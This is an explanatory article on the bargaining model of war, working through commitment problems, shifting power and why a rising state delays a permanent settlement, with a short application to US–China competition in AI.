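# Bargaining under shifting power: why a rising state delays settlement, and what this means for the US–China gap in AI

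## The basic model of bargaining between states

The bargaining model of war, from the study of international relations, treats a conflict between two states as a negotiation over something both want, such as territory or influence, in which either side can break off talks and fight. Political scientists use it to work out which deals two rivals could accept, and why rivals sometimes go to war when such a deal was available. Much of their interest is in cases where the balance of power is changing. A state gaining on its rival can expect better terms later, so it has a reason to delay a final agreement. The state losing ground may prefer to act while it is still strong. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently applied this reasoning to the United States and China, whose relative standing in AI could change quickly.

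### Why a costly war is puzzling

Most current work on bargaining between states goes back to James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the fact that wars are destructive and yet keep happening. Suppose two states fight and the border ends up fifty miles further east. Both would have done better to move it there without fighting, since they would have kept the soldiers and cities they lost. This holds even if the winner thinks the war was worth it, because the winner would have preferred the same gain without a war. So a state's expectation that it would gain more than it lost explains little about why it went to war. An explanation has to show why the two sides didn't agree to the new border without fighting.

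Fearon granted that some leaders are irrational and misjudge the losses war will bring, and that others enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He thought both facts important in practice, but set them aside to ask whether war can still happen when each state is a single rational actor that takes all the losses from fighting into account.

### One prize, two states

Two states, A and B, bargain over a prize of size 1. In a deal, A gets a share x, between 0 and 1, and B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight instead, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both in the same units as the prize. Because these costs are relative to the stakes, a state with little to gain from winning has a high cost of war even if it expects little damage.

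Fighting is worth p − cA to A, on average, and 1 − p − cB to B. A will accept any deal in which its share, x, is at least p − cA. B will accept any deal in which its share, 1 − x, is at least 1 − p − cB, so x can be at most p + cB. Any split between p − cA and p + cB is therefore better than war for both sides. These deals form the bargaining range, whose width is cA + cB, so the range cannot be empty as long as cA and cB are positive.

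With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. These are the states' reservation values, the least each will accept in a deal, because each could get that much without one. B can let A have up to 0.7 and still keep 0.3, so both states would accept any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. War would leave them with a combined 0.8 from a prize worth 1, so agreeing saves them 0.2, which is the width of that range.

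The bargaining process determines where in the range the deal falls. In Fearon's version, A makes a demand and B can only give in or fight. If A knows B's costs, it demands 0.7, and B accepts 0.3, exactly what it would expect from war. A peaceful outcome can therefore be very lopsided. The range also moves with p. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, and A could get more than before without fighting.

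The argument rests on three fairly mild assumptions: p has a true value, even if the two states disagree about what it is; neither state prefers a coin toss for the whole prize to a certain half; and the prize is divisible. Treating war as all or nothing seems cruder, but it matters less than it seems. *Applications* (2023), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the model, points out that p can equally stand for the share of the prize A would hold after the war, with the same expected payoffs.

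### How a deal can fail

Fearon found three reasons rational states might still fail to settle within the bargaining range: they have private information and reason to misrepresent it, they cannot commit to a deal, or they cannot divide the prize.

Private information is what a state knows about its own forces or willingness to fight that its rival does not. It can prevent the two states from finding any settlement in the bargaining range. If the costs are still 0.1, but A believes its chance of winning is 0.8 while B puts it at 0.5, then A insists on at least 0.7, B will concede no more than 0.6, and they can't agree. In principle, they could share what they know, settle on one estimate and find a deal. They don't because each does better in the bargaining if the other overestimates its strength or resolve.

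The same difficulty arises when both agree on p. Suppose p is again 0.6, but A cannot tell whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. B would accept a demand of 0.7 in either case. It would accept a demand of 0.9 only if its costs are high, and otherwise there would be a war worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand therefore gives A more on average if A thinks B's costs are probably high. B cannot convince A by announcing that its costs are low, because a B with high costs would say the same thing to keep 0.3 of the prize instead of 0.1. B has to do something that a less determined state would not dare to do, such as mobilising its army, but such steps can themselves cause a war.

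Fearon's historical cases fit this quite well. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight, and their foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a more accurate estimate, but it could not prove its estimate was right without revealing how it planned to fight.

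Private information has limits as an explanation for war, however. Fearon himself said he knew of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's firmness in a crisis as evidence that their own chances of winning were lower, as rational leaders who lacked information should. Robert Powell raised a more basic objection in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). If ignorance is the only obstacle to a settlement, learning should bring peace, but sometimes it leads to war. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims, as it was for much of the 1930s, and went to war once it had become fairly confident that it could not accept what he wanted. Ignorance is also a poor explanation for long civil wars, since after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other well.

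A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them would later have reason to break it and nobody could stop it. Within a country, a firm that breaks a contract can be taken to court, and the police can enforce the ruling. States have no such authority above them, a condition that theorists call anarchy. Fearon argued that anarchy matters because it rules out deals that one side would later want to break. Many earlier writers had treated anarchy as a cause of war in its own right, on the grounds that nothing prevents states from fighting. Fearon thought this too quick, because the lack of an enforcer doesn't give a state a reason to start a destructive war.

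Fearon's illustration is a pair of gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can credibly promise not to. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. States are in a similar position when striking first brings a large military advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did, with costs still at 0.1. A then needs at least 0.65 of the prize to leave B alone, while B will attack if A takes more than 0.55. Many splits would be better for both than war, but under any of them at least one side would gain by attacking first. Fearon doubted that the advantage of surprise is often large enough to cause war by itself, and thought it more likely to narrow the range of possible settlements and so make other problems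 worse.

Commitment can also fail when states are negotiating over something that affects their later bargaining power, such as territory or weapons. It can fail, too, when power is shifting for reasons outside the deal, because a state that will be stronger next year has trouble promising to respect this year's terms. Powell argued that all of these cases share the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

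The remaining explanation is that the prize cannot be divided. Only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne, and a dispute over the choice led to the Franco-Prussian War. If every possible outcome gives one side less than its reservation value, the two may fight. Fearon accepted that this is logically possible but did not find it very convincing, because states can pay each other in money or link one quarrel to another, and could in principle take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and considered buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Fearon also noted that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

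Powell took the point about lots further. Suppose the prize is indivisible and, as before, A would win a war with probability 0.6. The two states could instead hold a lottery that gives A the prize with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. This avoids the losses from fighting, so the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war. Both states would therefore do better with the lottery, but the loser of the draw could fight instead of handing over the prize. Powell compared this to arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. On his account, indivisibility is a commitment problem too, which leaves two rational explanations for war instead of three. The argument seems right, at least for states that care only about what they get and not about how the matter is decided.

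### Adding time

The model so far has a single round, but real rivals bargain for decades, and their relative strength changes over that time. If one state's bargaining power looks likely to grow relative to its rival's, it is the rising state and its rival is the declining state. A declining state may still be growing in absolute terms. For example, a state whose economy grows by 2 per cent a year can be declining if its rival's economy grows by 6 per cent and the difference affects what each can demand.

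A state's discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a benefit in the next round compared with the same benefit now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and the same benefit a round later is worth 0.81. A benefit of 1 in every round, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. With a discount factor of 0.5, it adds up to only 2. A state may have a low discount factor because it is impatient or because it believes there may not be a next round.

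Once the model includes time, it also has to distinguish two kinds of agreement. A settlement is meant to fix the terms for a long time, while an interim deal covers only the present, and both sides know they will renegotiate it. Under an interim deal that gives A 0.6 this year, A can ask for more next year if its position improves. Under a settlement at 0.6, A would have to keep accepting 0.6 even if its chance of winning a war rose to 0.8 and it could get 0.7 by fighting.

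A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and pre-emptively when it believes the rival is about to attack. The gunslingers have a pre-emptive problem. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Jack Levy, 1987) traces the preventive motive to leaders' perception that their state's power is declining relative to a rising adversary's, and to their fear of what will follow. Germany's worry before 1914 about the growth of the Russian army was preventive, because it did not depend on expecting a Russian attack that year.

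### Why the theory is now applied to AI

AI seems to combine the two main obstacles to a deal. It is hard to measure from outside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. AI might also shift power very fast. Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, considers this commitment problem the more serious obstacle, because a country that gained a decisive advantage from AI far more capable than people could ignore its earlier promises, and its rivals know this. (He writes of "pre-emptive" war, but the motive he describes is preventive.) *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how Washington could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if it got that far ahead. Fearon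 is more sceptical that AI would give any country such an advantage. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will not end the ability of nuclear powers to destroy each other. If he is right, the costs of war between the United States and China will stay enormous whoever leads in AI, and the bargaining range between them will stay wide.

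## Why a large, rapid shift in power can rule out every deal

Nobody can hold a rising state to today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining state has to consider what its rival will leave it later. If that share is small enough, even getting the whole prize today won't make up for the later loss.

### Two periods, worked through

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) gives a version of this argument with two periods, today and tomorrow. In each period a rising state, A, proposes a split of a prize of size 1, and a declining state, B, either accepts or fights. A would win a war with probability p1 today and a higher probability p2 tomorrow. The winner keeps the whole prize from then on, and each state bears its cost of war once. B's discount factor is d and its cost of war is c. Both states know all these numbers, so neither has private information.

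It is easiest to start with tomorrow. B can get 1 − p2 − c by fighting then, so A offers exactly that much and B accepts. Today, A can offer B at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. The most B can get from peace is therefore

1 + d(1 − p2 − c).

If B fights today instead, it has a chance of 1 − p1 of winning the prize for both periods, which is worth 1 + d. War today is worth

(1 − p1)(1 + d) − c.

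B fights if the second amount is larger than the first. Rearranging gives Chadefaux's Proposition 1, that no peaceful equilibrium exists if

p2 > p1(1 + d)/d + c(1 − d)/d.

An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which neither state could do better by changing only its own strategy, and neither relies on a threat or promise it would not carry out when the time came.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.2 today, B's discount factor is 0.9 and B's war cost is 0.1. The threshold for A's chance tomorrow is then about 0.43. War today is worth 0.8 × 1.9 − 0.1, or 1.42, to B. If A's chance will rise to 0.7, B can expect only 0.2 of the prize tomorrow, which is worth 0.18 now. Even if A gave up the entire prize today, peace would be worth only 1 + 0.18, or 1.18, to B, so B attacks.

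Both states lose from the war. If A has the same discount factor and war cost as B, the war is worth 0.28 to A. A deal that gave B three quarters of the prize in both periods would be worth about 1.43 to B and 0.48 to A, so both would prefer it to war. But A would get only a quarter of the prize tomorrow, when it could get 0.6 by fighting. A would therefore break the deal, and B knows this today.

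Now suppose A's chance will rise only to 0.4. B can expect 0.5 tomorrow, which is worth 0.45 now, so it needs another 0.97 today to match the 1.42 it could get from war. A can avoid war by handing over 0.97 of the prize and keeping 0.03. If A's chance had stayed at 0.2, handing over 0.79 would have been enough, so A gives up an extra 0.18 today because it will be stronger tomorrow.

As long as the peace holds, B gets 1.42 in total and A gets the remaining 0.48, whether A's chance rises to 0.4 or doesn't rise at all. A gains nothing overall from its growth because it has to compensate B in advance. If A grows past the threshold, it gets only 0.28 from war, so it would be better off growing less. Chadefaux shows that war never occurs in this model if the states can also bargain over the sources of their power.

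Bargaining fails here largely because A can offer only so much today. With a rise to 0.7, B would need 1.24 today to stay at peace. A would rather give up that much than fight, but the whole prize is worth only 1. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, calls this a kind of liquidity constraint and suggests that loans or help from third parties could ease it. The same limit makes fighting more likely in hard times. Powell's example is Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of coups, in which a government elected by the poor would like to buy off a rich elite with low taxes. In a recession the elite has little to lose from a coup, and the government cannot offer more than a tax rate of zero. The government could promise to keep taxes low after the recovery, but by then the elite would no longer be able to threaten a coup, so it stages one during the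 recession.

### A condition that holds whoever makes the offers

The threshold of 0.43 depends on A making all the offers. A can then offer B tomorrow only what B would get from war, and keep everything the two states save by not fighting, so B's cost of war has little effect on the threshold. Tripling that cost to 0.3 raises the threshold only to about 0.46, because a higher cost makes war less attractive to B today but also lets A offer B less tomorrow.

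Powell looked for a condition that does not depend on the bargaining procedure. Whatever the procedure, either state can always fight, so a peaceful path has to give each of them at least its war value at every point. B must get its war value counted from today. A must get at least its war value counted from tomorrow, which has to be discounted by one period. If the two together come to more than there is to divide, peace is impossible. In symbols, bargaining fails if

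W_B(today) + d × W_A(tomorrow) > V,

where W is the value of going to war and V is the value of the whole prize over all periods. In the two-period example V is 1.9 and B's war value today is 1.42. If A's chance rises to 0.7, its war value tomorrow is 0.6, which is worth 0.54 today. The sum is 1.96, so no deal can work. The condition starts to hold when A's chance rises above about 0.63.

Between 0.43 and 0.63, the outcome depends on who makes the offers. If B makes tomorrow's offer, it can give A only A's war value and keep the rest. B then expects a larger payoff tomorrow, so it has less reason to fight today.

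| A's chance of winning tomorrow | War today, worth to B | Best peace for B if A makes tomorrow's offer | Best peace for B if B makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 1.54 |
| 0.7 | 1.42 | 1.18 | 1.36 |

So with a rise to 0.5, B attacks if A will set the terms tomorrow and stays at peace if B will set them. Real negotiations rarely give either side the sole right to make offers, so the exact thresholds in this literature shouldn't be taken very seriously, though the direction of the effects is more robust.

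Powell also rearranged the condition to show that bargaining fails when the gain in A's war value from one period to the next, after discounting, exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states save by not fighting. With a rise to 0.7, A's war value goes from 0.28 to 0.54, a gain of 0.26. The surplus is only 0.2, the sum of the two war costs, so bargaining fails. Powell had proved a general form of this result in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), and it covers the war between a rising and a declining state that he had analysed in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999).

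### A longer future

Two periods understate the problem in one respect. Today's prize is more than half of everything there is to divide, so handing it over goes a long way. If A had started with an even chance of winning, no rise would have been large enough to cause war in the two-period version. Fearon's original model of preventive war has no last period. A's chance of winning rises once, after the first period, and then stays where it is. In that version, B attacks if

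d × p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)².

With the same numbers as before, a rise in A's chance of winning from 0.2 to anything above about 0.22 is enough to rule out every deal. The flow of future prizes is now worth 10, and A can still offer only 1 today. This threshold is probably too low to be realistic, because B loses only a one-time 0.1 by fighting for a chance at a prize worth 10. Powell assumed instead that war destroys a fraction of everything the states could have shared, and let the declining state make the offers. If that fraction is a tenth, A's chance has to rise above about 0.35.

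A declining state that cares more about the future is also more willing to fight. In the two-period example, raising B's discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.43. This runs against a familiar idea in international relations, that states cooperate more when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. That idea comes from games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that cheats today can expect its partner to retaliate tomorrow. When power is shifting, the declining state expects to do badly tomorrow even if it cooperates today, so a longer future gives it more to lose.

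All of these conditions compare one period with the next, and it isn't obvious how long a period is. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 over twenty years is one large shift if states can renegotiate or attack only once in that time, but a series of small ones if they can do so every year. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Colin Krainin, 2017) extends the theory to shifts that continue over many periods, and shows that a slow shift can also cause war if it lasts long enough.

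Suppose A's chance of winning a war rises by 0.02 a year for twenty years, from 0.2 to 0.6. Both states have a discount factor of 0.99, so the whole flow of prizes is worth 100, and war would destroy a tenth of it. Fighting today is worth 0.8 × 90, or 72, to B. Fighting next year would be worth 0.22 × 90, or 19.8, to A, which is 19.6 after discounting. These two values add up to 91.6, which is less than 100, so Powell's condition gives no reason to expect war. But in twenty years A's war value will be 54, which is worth about 44 today. A peaceful path would have to give B at least 72 and A at least 44, which is more than the 100 available, so war has to come at some point before the twenty years are up.

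B's attack need not come in the first year. If power shifts slowly at first and faster later, A can make it worthwhile for B to wait. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by only 0.002 a year for two years before the twenty years of faster growth begin. B can then take about nine tenths of the prize in each of the slow years and lose almost nothing by delaying its attack until just before the fast growth begins. An observer who saw several peaceful years at the start of such a shift could wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

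The outcome depends heavily on how patient the states are. If both had a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99, A could buy B off every year and the steady rise from 0.2 to 0.6 would pass without war, because states that impatient give very little weight to what happens in twenty years.

### One mechanism behind several kinds of war

In a preventive war, power shifts because one state's economy or army is growing faster than the other's. Powell argued that two other commitment problems work the same way, although neither requires a state's economy or army to grow.

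When striking first brings an advantage, choosing to negotiate shifts power to the other state. In the earlier gunslinger-like example, A's chance of winning falls by 0.3 if it talks and B strikes first. The two states save only 0.2 by staying at peace, so the shift is again larger than the bargaining surplus.

Territory is a more complicated case. A state that gives up a strategic area, such as the Golan Heights, is weaker in the next round of bargaining and may have to give up more. It seems to follow that the state should fight at once instead of making the first concession. Fearon showed in 1996 that this doesn't follow if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The state making the demands asks each time for just enough to leave its rival indifferent between conceding and fighting. The rival is pushed back step by step, and no war occurs. (Chadefaux points out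 that this result assumes both states value the future equally.)

Conceding even a small piece of land can lead to war if the land contains a mountain pass or river crossing that abruptly changes the balance of power. The state that holds it will fight if conceding it would shift power by more than avoiding war would save. How large the shift has to be again depends on who makes the offers. If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits and the state that has to concede makes the offers, control of the pass must change the chance of winning by at least 0.11 for war to break out. If the state demanding the land makes the offers, a shift of any size can be enough when both states are very patient.

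Powell found a similar problem inside states. Suppose country A would win a war against B with probability 0.5, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. If each country were a single actor, both would accept any deal that gave A between 0.45 and 0.55 of the prize. But A's government has to share what the country gets with an opposition. Whichever is in power takes 80 per cent, and the other gets 20 per cent. The government has an even chance of staying in office if it makes peace, and a 90 per cent chance if it fights and wins. A peace that gives A a share x is worth 0.5x to the government, while war is worth about 0.33, so the government will insist on at least 0.67 of the prize for A. B won't concede more than 0.55. Both of A's factions could gain from peace if the opposition could promise to compensate the government after taking office, but it cannot make that promise believable.

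Powell also described how a commitment problem can lead rational states to war even when power does not shift. If two states must keep spending on arms to deter each other, one of them may prefer to fight once and end the expense. For very patient states, this happens whenever their combined yearly spending on deterrence is a larger share of the prize than war would destroy.

### How large a shift is plausible?

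The mechanism's main weakness is that it requires a shift in power larger than the entire bargaining surplus. In his *Commitment Problems* chapter, Powell concedes that such a shift seems very large, and that states could offset part of it by spending more on arms. He leaves open how important shifting power will prove in practice.

The best statistical evidence he could cite comes from American state politics, where a few seats can transfer control of a legislature. Rui de Figueiredo found support for the prediction that a party which expects to lose the legislature will lock in its policies while it can, for example by giving the governor a veto over individual budget items. The party has the same motive as a declining country, but the shift in power depends on a rule that gives the majority control, and relations between countries have no such rule. Civil wars are closer to the theory's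 subject. Fearon and David Laitin studied 30 civil wars chosen at random from 139 and found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the war ending. Most of those changes did not seem to be a response to events in the war, so they are plausible examples of a sudden shift in power caused from outside.

### Laboratory tests

Historical cases make it hard to isolate the effect of a power shift, because states that fear decline usually also lack information about their rivals. Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) separated the two in a laboratory by varying one while holding the other fixed. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict between subjects. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference.

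Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested the more surprising prediction, that a longer expected future makes war more likely. He recruited 72 students and paired them anonymously to play Fearon's model on computers. One player proposed how to split a dollar, and the other could accept or reject the offer. A rejection started a lottery that cost each player 20 cents. The player making the offers had a 30 per cent chance of winning in the first period and 70 per cent from the second period on. The winner collected a dollar in every remaining period.

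After each period the computer ended the game or let it continue. For half of the students the chance of continuing was 30 per cent, and for the other half it was 70 per cent. This stands in for the discount factor, although it captures only the likelihood of a next round and not impatience. With the short future, the theory predicts that the stronger-to-be player will offer 73 cents in the first period and that the other will accept. With the long future, the declining player should reject any offer. (Tingley chose the numbers so that a game of only two periods would have been peaceful in both groups.)

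Each student played every other student in the session, then repeated the whole cycle. In the second cycle, declining players rejected 63 per cent of first-period offers when the future was long and 51 per cent when it was short, which is fairly weak evidence of a difference (one-tailed p = 0.08). When Tingley excluded offers of less than half the prize, which players in both groups almost always rejected, the rates were 61 and 45 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The difference was even more significant among offers of 70 cents or more, where the theory predicts the sharpest contrast. Tingley also cites an independent experiment by Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas, which used a different model and also found more conflict when the future was longer.

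The effect is therefore in the predicted direction but much smaller than predicted. Rejections rose by 12 percentage points, when they should have gone from none to all. Some of the rejections in the short-future group were reasonable, since the average offer there was 63 cents and, in theory, a declining player should reject anything below 73. But more than a third of the players with a long future accepted offers they should have rejected.

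An experiment with students playing for about twenty dollars can test whether people who understand the incentives respond to them as predicted, or whether something like a sense of fairness overrides the effect. The theory passed this test. Such an experiment cannot show how often real shifts in power are large enough to matter, because the experimenter chooses the shift and tells everyone what it will be. It also leaves out the deaths, domestic politics and disputed estimates that governments have to deal with. Tingley called it an open question whether results from students carry over to political leaders, though he saw no clear reason why leaders would behave in the opposite way.

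Experience may matter more than who the subjects are. The gap between the two groups was generally larger in the second cycle, after each student had played eleven opponents, and Tingley attributed this to learning. A leader deciding on a preventive war has usually never faced that decision before, so the weaker results from the first cycle are arguably the better guide to how leaders behave.

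## Why a rising state prefers to wait

A state that expects to be stronger next year can ask for more then, so it gives something up by signing a long-term agreement now. How much it gives up depends on how far and how soon its position will improve, and on how much it cares about the future.

### The price of a permanent settlement

Suppose two states divide a prize of size 1 in every period, and there is no last period. The rising state can bargain for a share of 0.5 today and 0.8 in every later period. Leave war aside for the moment. With a discount factor, d, of 0.9, a benefit of 1 in every period from the next one on is worth 9 today. If the rising state accepts an interim deal now and renegotiates later, it therefore gets 0.5 plus 9 × 0.8, or 7.7 in total. A settlement that fixed its share at s for good would be worth 10s, so it won't sign for less than 0.77. In general, the least it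 will accept is

(1 − d) × its share today + d × its share after the rise.

The result is much closer to 0.8 than to 0.5 because a patient state gives today's single period only a tenth of the total weight. With a discount factor of 0.5, the rising state would sign for 0.65. A patient state would also sign for less if its rise were further away, about 0.68 at five periods and about 0.60 at ten. A declining state that delays a settlement will have to concede more later.

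Popular versions of the argument usually stop about here. The American Interest's *Danger Falling Powers* (2018), for example, argues that a country whose position is steadily improving has little reason to force an early showdown when it could wait until others defer to it without a fight. This explains why the rising state turns down a permanent half, but not why the two states can't agree on 0.77.

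### Why the two states don't sign at 0.77

If the declining state has the same forecast and discount factor, it expects 0.5 today and 0.2 in every later period. That is worth as much to it as a permanent share of 0.23, which is what a settlement at 0.77 would leave it. Neither side would lose by signing today, and both could gain if signing saved them anything, such as a year of arming against each other. So if both states expect the rise and someone can enforce the deal, rising power alone gives them no reason to delay.

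A permanent settlement at 0.77 requires the declining state to concede first. It gives up 0.27 more today than it would under an interim deal, and in return keeps 0.23 of the prize in each later period instead of 0.2. The extra 0.03 a period is worth 9 × 0.03, or 0.27, which equals what it gives up today. But once the rising state can get 0.8, it has reason to reopen a deal that gives it 0.77. If it does, the declining state has given up 0.27 and gained nothing. The declining state expects this, so it won't concede in advance. The rising state won't accept a permanent share of 0.5, so the two states make an interim deal instead.

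A penalty of slightly more than 0.03 per period would be enough to make the rising state keep its word. The penalty is small, but someone would have to impose it on a state that had just become stronger. The two states could also write a treaty that gives the rising state 0.5 now and 0.8 later, with no advance payment. They would not have to negotiate again, but the treaty would not protect the declining state against its decline.

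Delay can have other causes, including disagreement about how far power will shift. It can occur even when power isn't shifting and both states would keep their promises.

### Holding out for better terms

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that a long future can make it harder for states to choose which agreement to enforce. The familiar idea that a long future helps states cooperate concerns enforcement, which comes after this choice.

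His model has two phases. In the first, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each wants a different one. They hold out until one gives in, and both are worse off for as long as they have no deal. In the second phase they carry out the deal, and each can gain by cheating until the other notices. The states would have no reason to bargain seriously in the first phase if neither deal could survive the second. If both deals could survive, each state bargains for the extra benefit its preferred deal would bring over the life of the agreement.

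Let x and y be the first state's share under the deal it prefers and the deal its rival prefers. Let c1 and c2 be what each state loses per year without a deal, and let r be the rate at which both discount the future (a low r corresponds to a discount factor near 1). Unless one side gives in at once, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)]).

In Fearon's numerical example, x is 1, y is 0 and each state loses 5 a year without a deal. Compared with having no deal, a state therefore gains only 20 per cent more from its preferred deal than from giving in. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the average delay is a year, and the states have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within that time. The average delay rises to two years at a discount rate of 5 per cent and to ten years at 1 per cent. These are the longest average delays consistent with rational play, and the model also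 allows shorter ones.

A more patient state waits longer because it gives more weight to the years in which it will enjoy the better deal, and because it minds another month of waiting less. States also wait longer when they expect the agreement to last longer. Central banks that want to support a currency for a few weeks have little reason to hold out for better terms, but states negotiating a border that may last for generations have more reason to do so. Russia and Japan have forgone trade and investment for decades because of their dispute over the Kuril Islands. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made the main concessions just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out.

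A rising state that has to fix terms for decades therefore has a second reason to hold out, besides expecting its position to improve. It has much less at stake in a one-year deal, so it will probably sign short agreements fairly readily and long ones slowly.

The result depends on there being only two possible deals. In the usual models, states that know each other's costs and can propose any split agree immediately, however patient they are. For delay to occur, something must prevent them from compromising. Fearon suggested that leaders may need to win over ministries and interest groups before each new offer, or that a state may hold out to prove it can do without a deal. When states have private information, bargaining theory does not clearly predict whether patience causes delay.

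The historical evidence is also rough. Fearon had no good way to measure how much leaders discount the future, so he used the expected duration of an agreement instead. But long-lasting agreements differ from short ones in other ways. For example, his cases of long standoffs include civil wars, where he acknowledged that the difficulty of making believable promises is crucial. He did propose a useful way to distinguish this problem from a dispute over terms. States that expect any deal to collapse can be expected to make vague declarations or not negotiate at all. If they spend years arguing over details, they probably expect the deal to hold.

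Fearon's best example of a state holding out for better terms is the United States in the 1950s. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He called the greater American potential "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Matthew Evangelista, a historian of these negotiations, had concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine. Fearon's reading seems better, at least for Dulles, because someone who would refuse an agreement on any terms has no reason to worry about giving up an advantage for too little. Dulles thought the United States was already the stronger state and that its bargaining position would improve. But the Soviet Union kept up the arms race for another three decades.

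### Giving ground while waiting

A state can delay a settlement and still make large concessions. In the standard models, the rising state makes concessions now to gain time to grow stronger. In the earlier two-period example, it conceded 0.97 of the prize when its chance of winning a war was about to double.

A patient state loses little by making interim concessions. Suppose the rising state lets its rival have an extra 0.2 today, and so gets 0.3 now and 0.8 in every later period. This is worth as much as a permanent share of 0.75, compared with 0.77 if it had conceded nothing. It would lose ten times as much by giving up 0.2 in a permanent settlement. It is therefore consistent for a state to be generous in this year's talks but refuse to discuss final terms, and its rival would be wrong to take the generosity as a sign that it is ready to settle.

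Gustav Stresemann, Germany's foreign minister for most of the 1920s, followed this approach. In a passage published on Zeringue's blog (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein writes that Stresemann understood early aggression would damage Germany's long-term goals. Stresemann reassured other European leaders, who then felt able to ease the pressure the Treaty of Versailles had put on Germany. Edelstein thinks the success of this reassurance mattered more than its sincerity.

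A declining state may find it hard to tell whether a rising state's cooperation is sincere. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*), rising states have a reason to feign good intentions by cooperating while they are weak. The declining state can use limited containment to reduce what a rising state gains by pretending, which makes cooperation better evidence that the rising state means well. A rising state may also help a declining one for reasons unrelated to waiting. In *Partnership or Predation*, Shifrinson (2020) argues that rising states generally support a declining power when they can use it against other great powers.

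Some rising states have not waited. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that the standard models predict that rising states will keep the peace so that their power can grow. Yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Monteiro and Debs ask why such a state would expect its situation to deteriorate if it stayed at peace. A state with that expectation has no reason to wait, however fast its economy is growing. The theory can fit these cases only if it considers leaders' expectations as well as growth figures, which makes it harder to test.

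### Why the established power often waits too

In the cases Edelstein studied for *Over the Horizon* (2017), declining states often cooperated with rising ones early in their relationship. This is puzzling if declining states have so much to fear from rising ones, because they should then try to hold them back early. Edelstein told Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018) that existing theories did not explain this early cooperation well.

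Edelstein argues that leaders differ in their time horizons. Confronting a rising power takes resources now, while most of the benefit comes later, so leaders with urgent problems put it off. Britain in the 1920s worried more about its economic troubles than about what Germany might do in the long run. Writing in Good Authority, Edelstein makes a similar argument about the United States after 2001. Washington was preoccupied with terrorism and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and it profited from trade with China, which was biding its time. Each side got what it wanted in the short term, but the trade also paid for China's military growth.

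In the earlier example, suppose the rising state's discount factor is still 0.9, but the established power's is only 0.8. The established power now cares more about keeping half of the prize today and less about being left with 0.2 later. It would permanently give up at most 0.74 of the prize, but the rising state wants at least 0.77, so they cannot agree on a fixed split even if a court could enforce it. The established power also has less reason to attack, because it gives less weight to its future losses. The two can therefore go on making interim deals for years.

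If the established power becomes more patient, with its discount factor rising to 0.95, it would accept a permanent split that gave the rising state up to about 0.785. A settlement then becomes possible if the two states can enforce it. If they can't, the same patience makes a preventive attack more attractive. By 2018 Edelstein thought the time horizons of the United States and China were shifting dangerously. In his Texas National Security Review essay *The Persistence of Great Power Politics*, he wrote that Washington was paying more attention to long-term threats while China was becoming more assertive in the short term.

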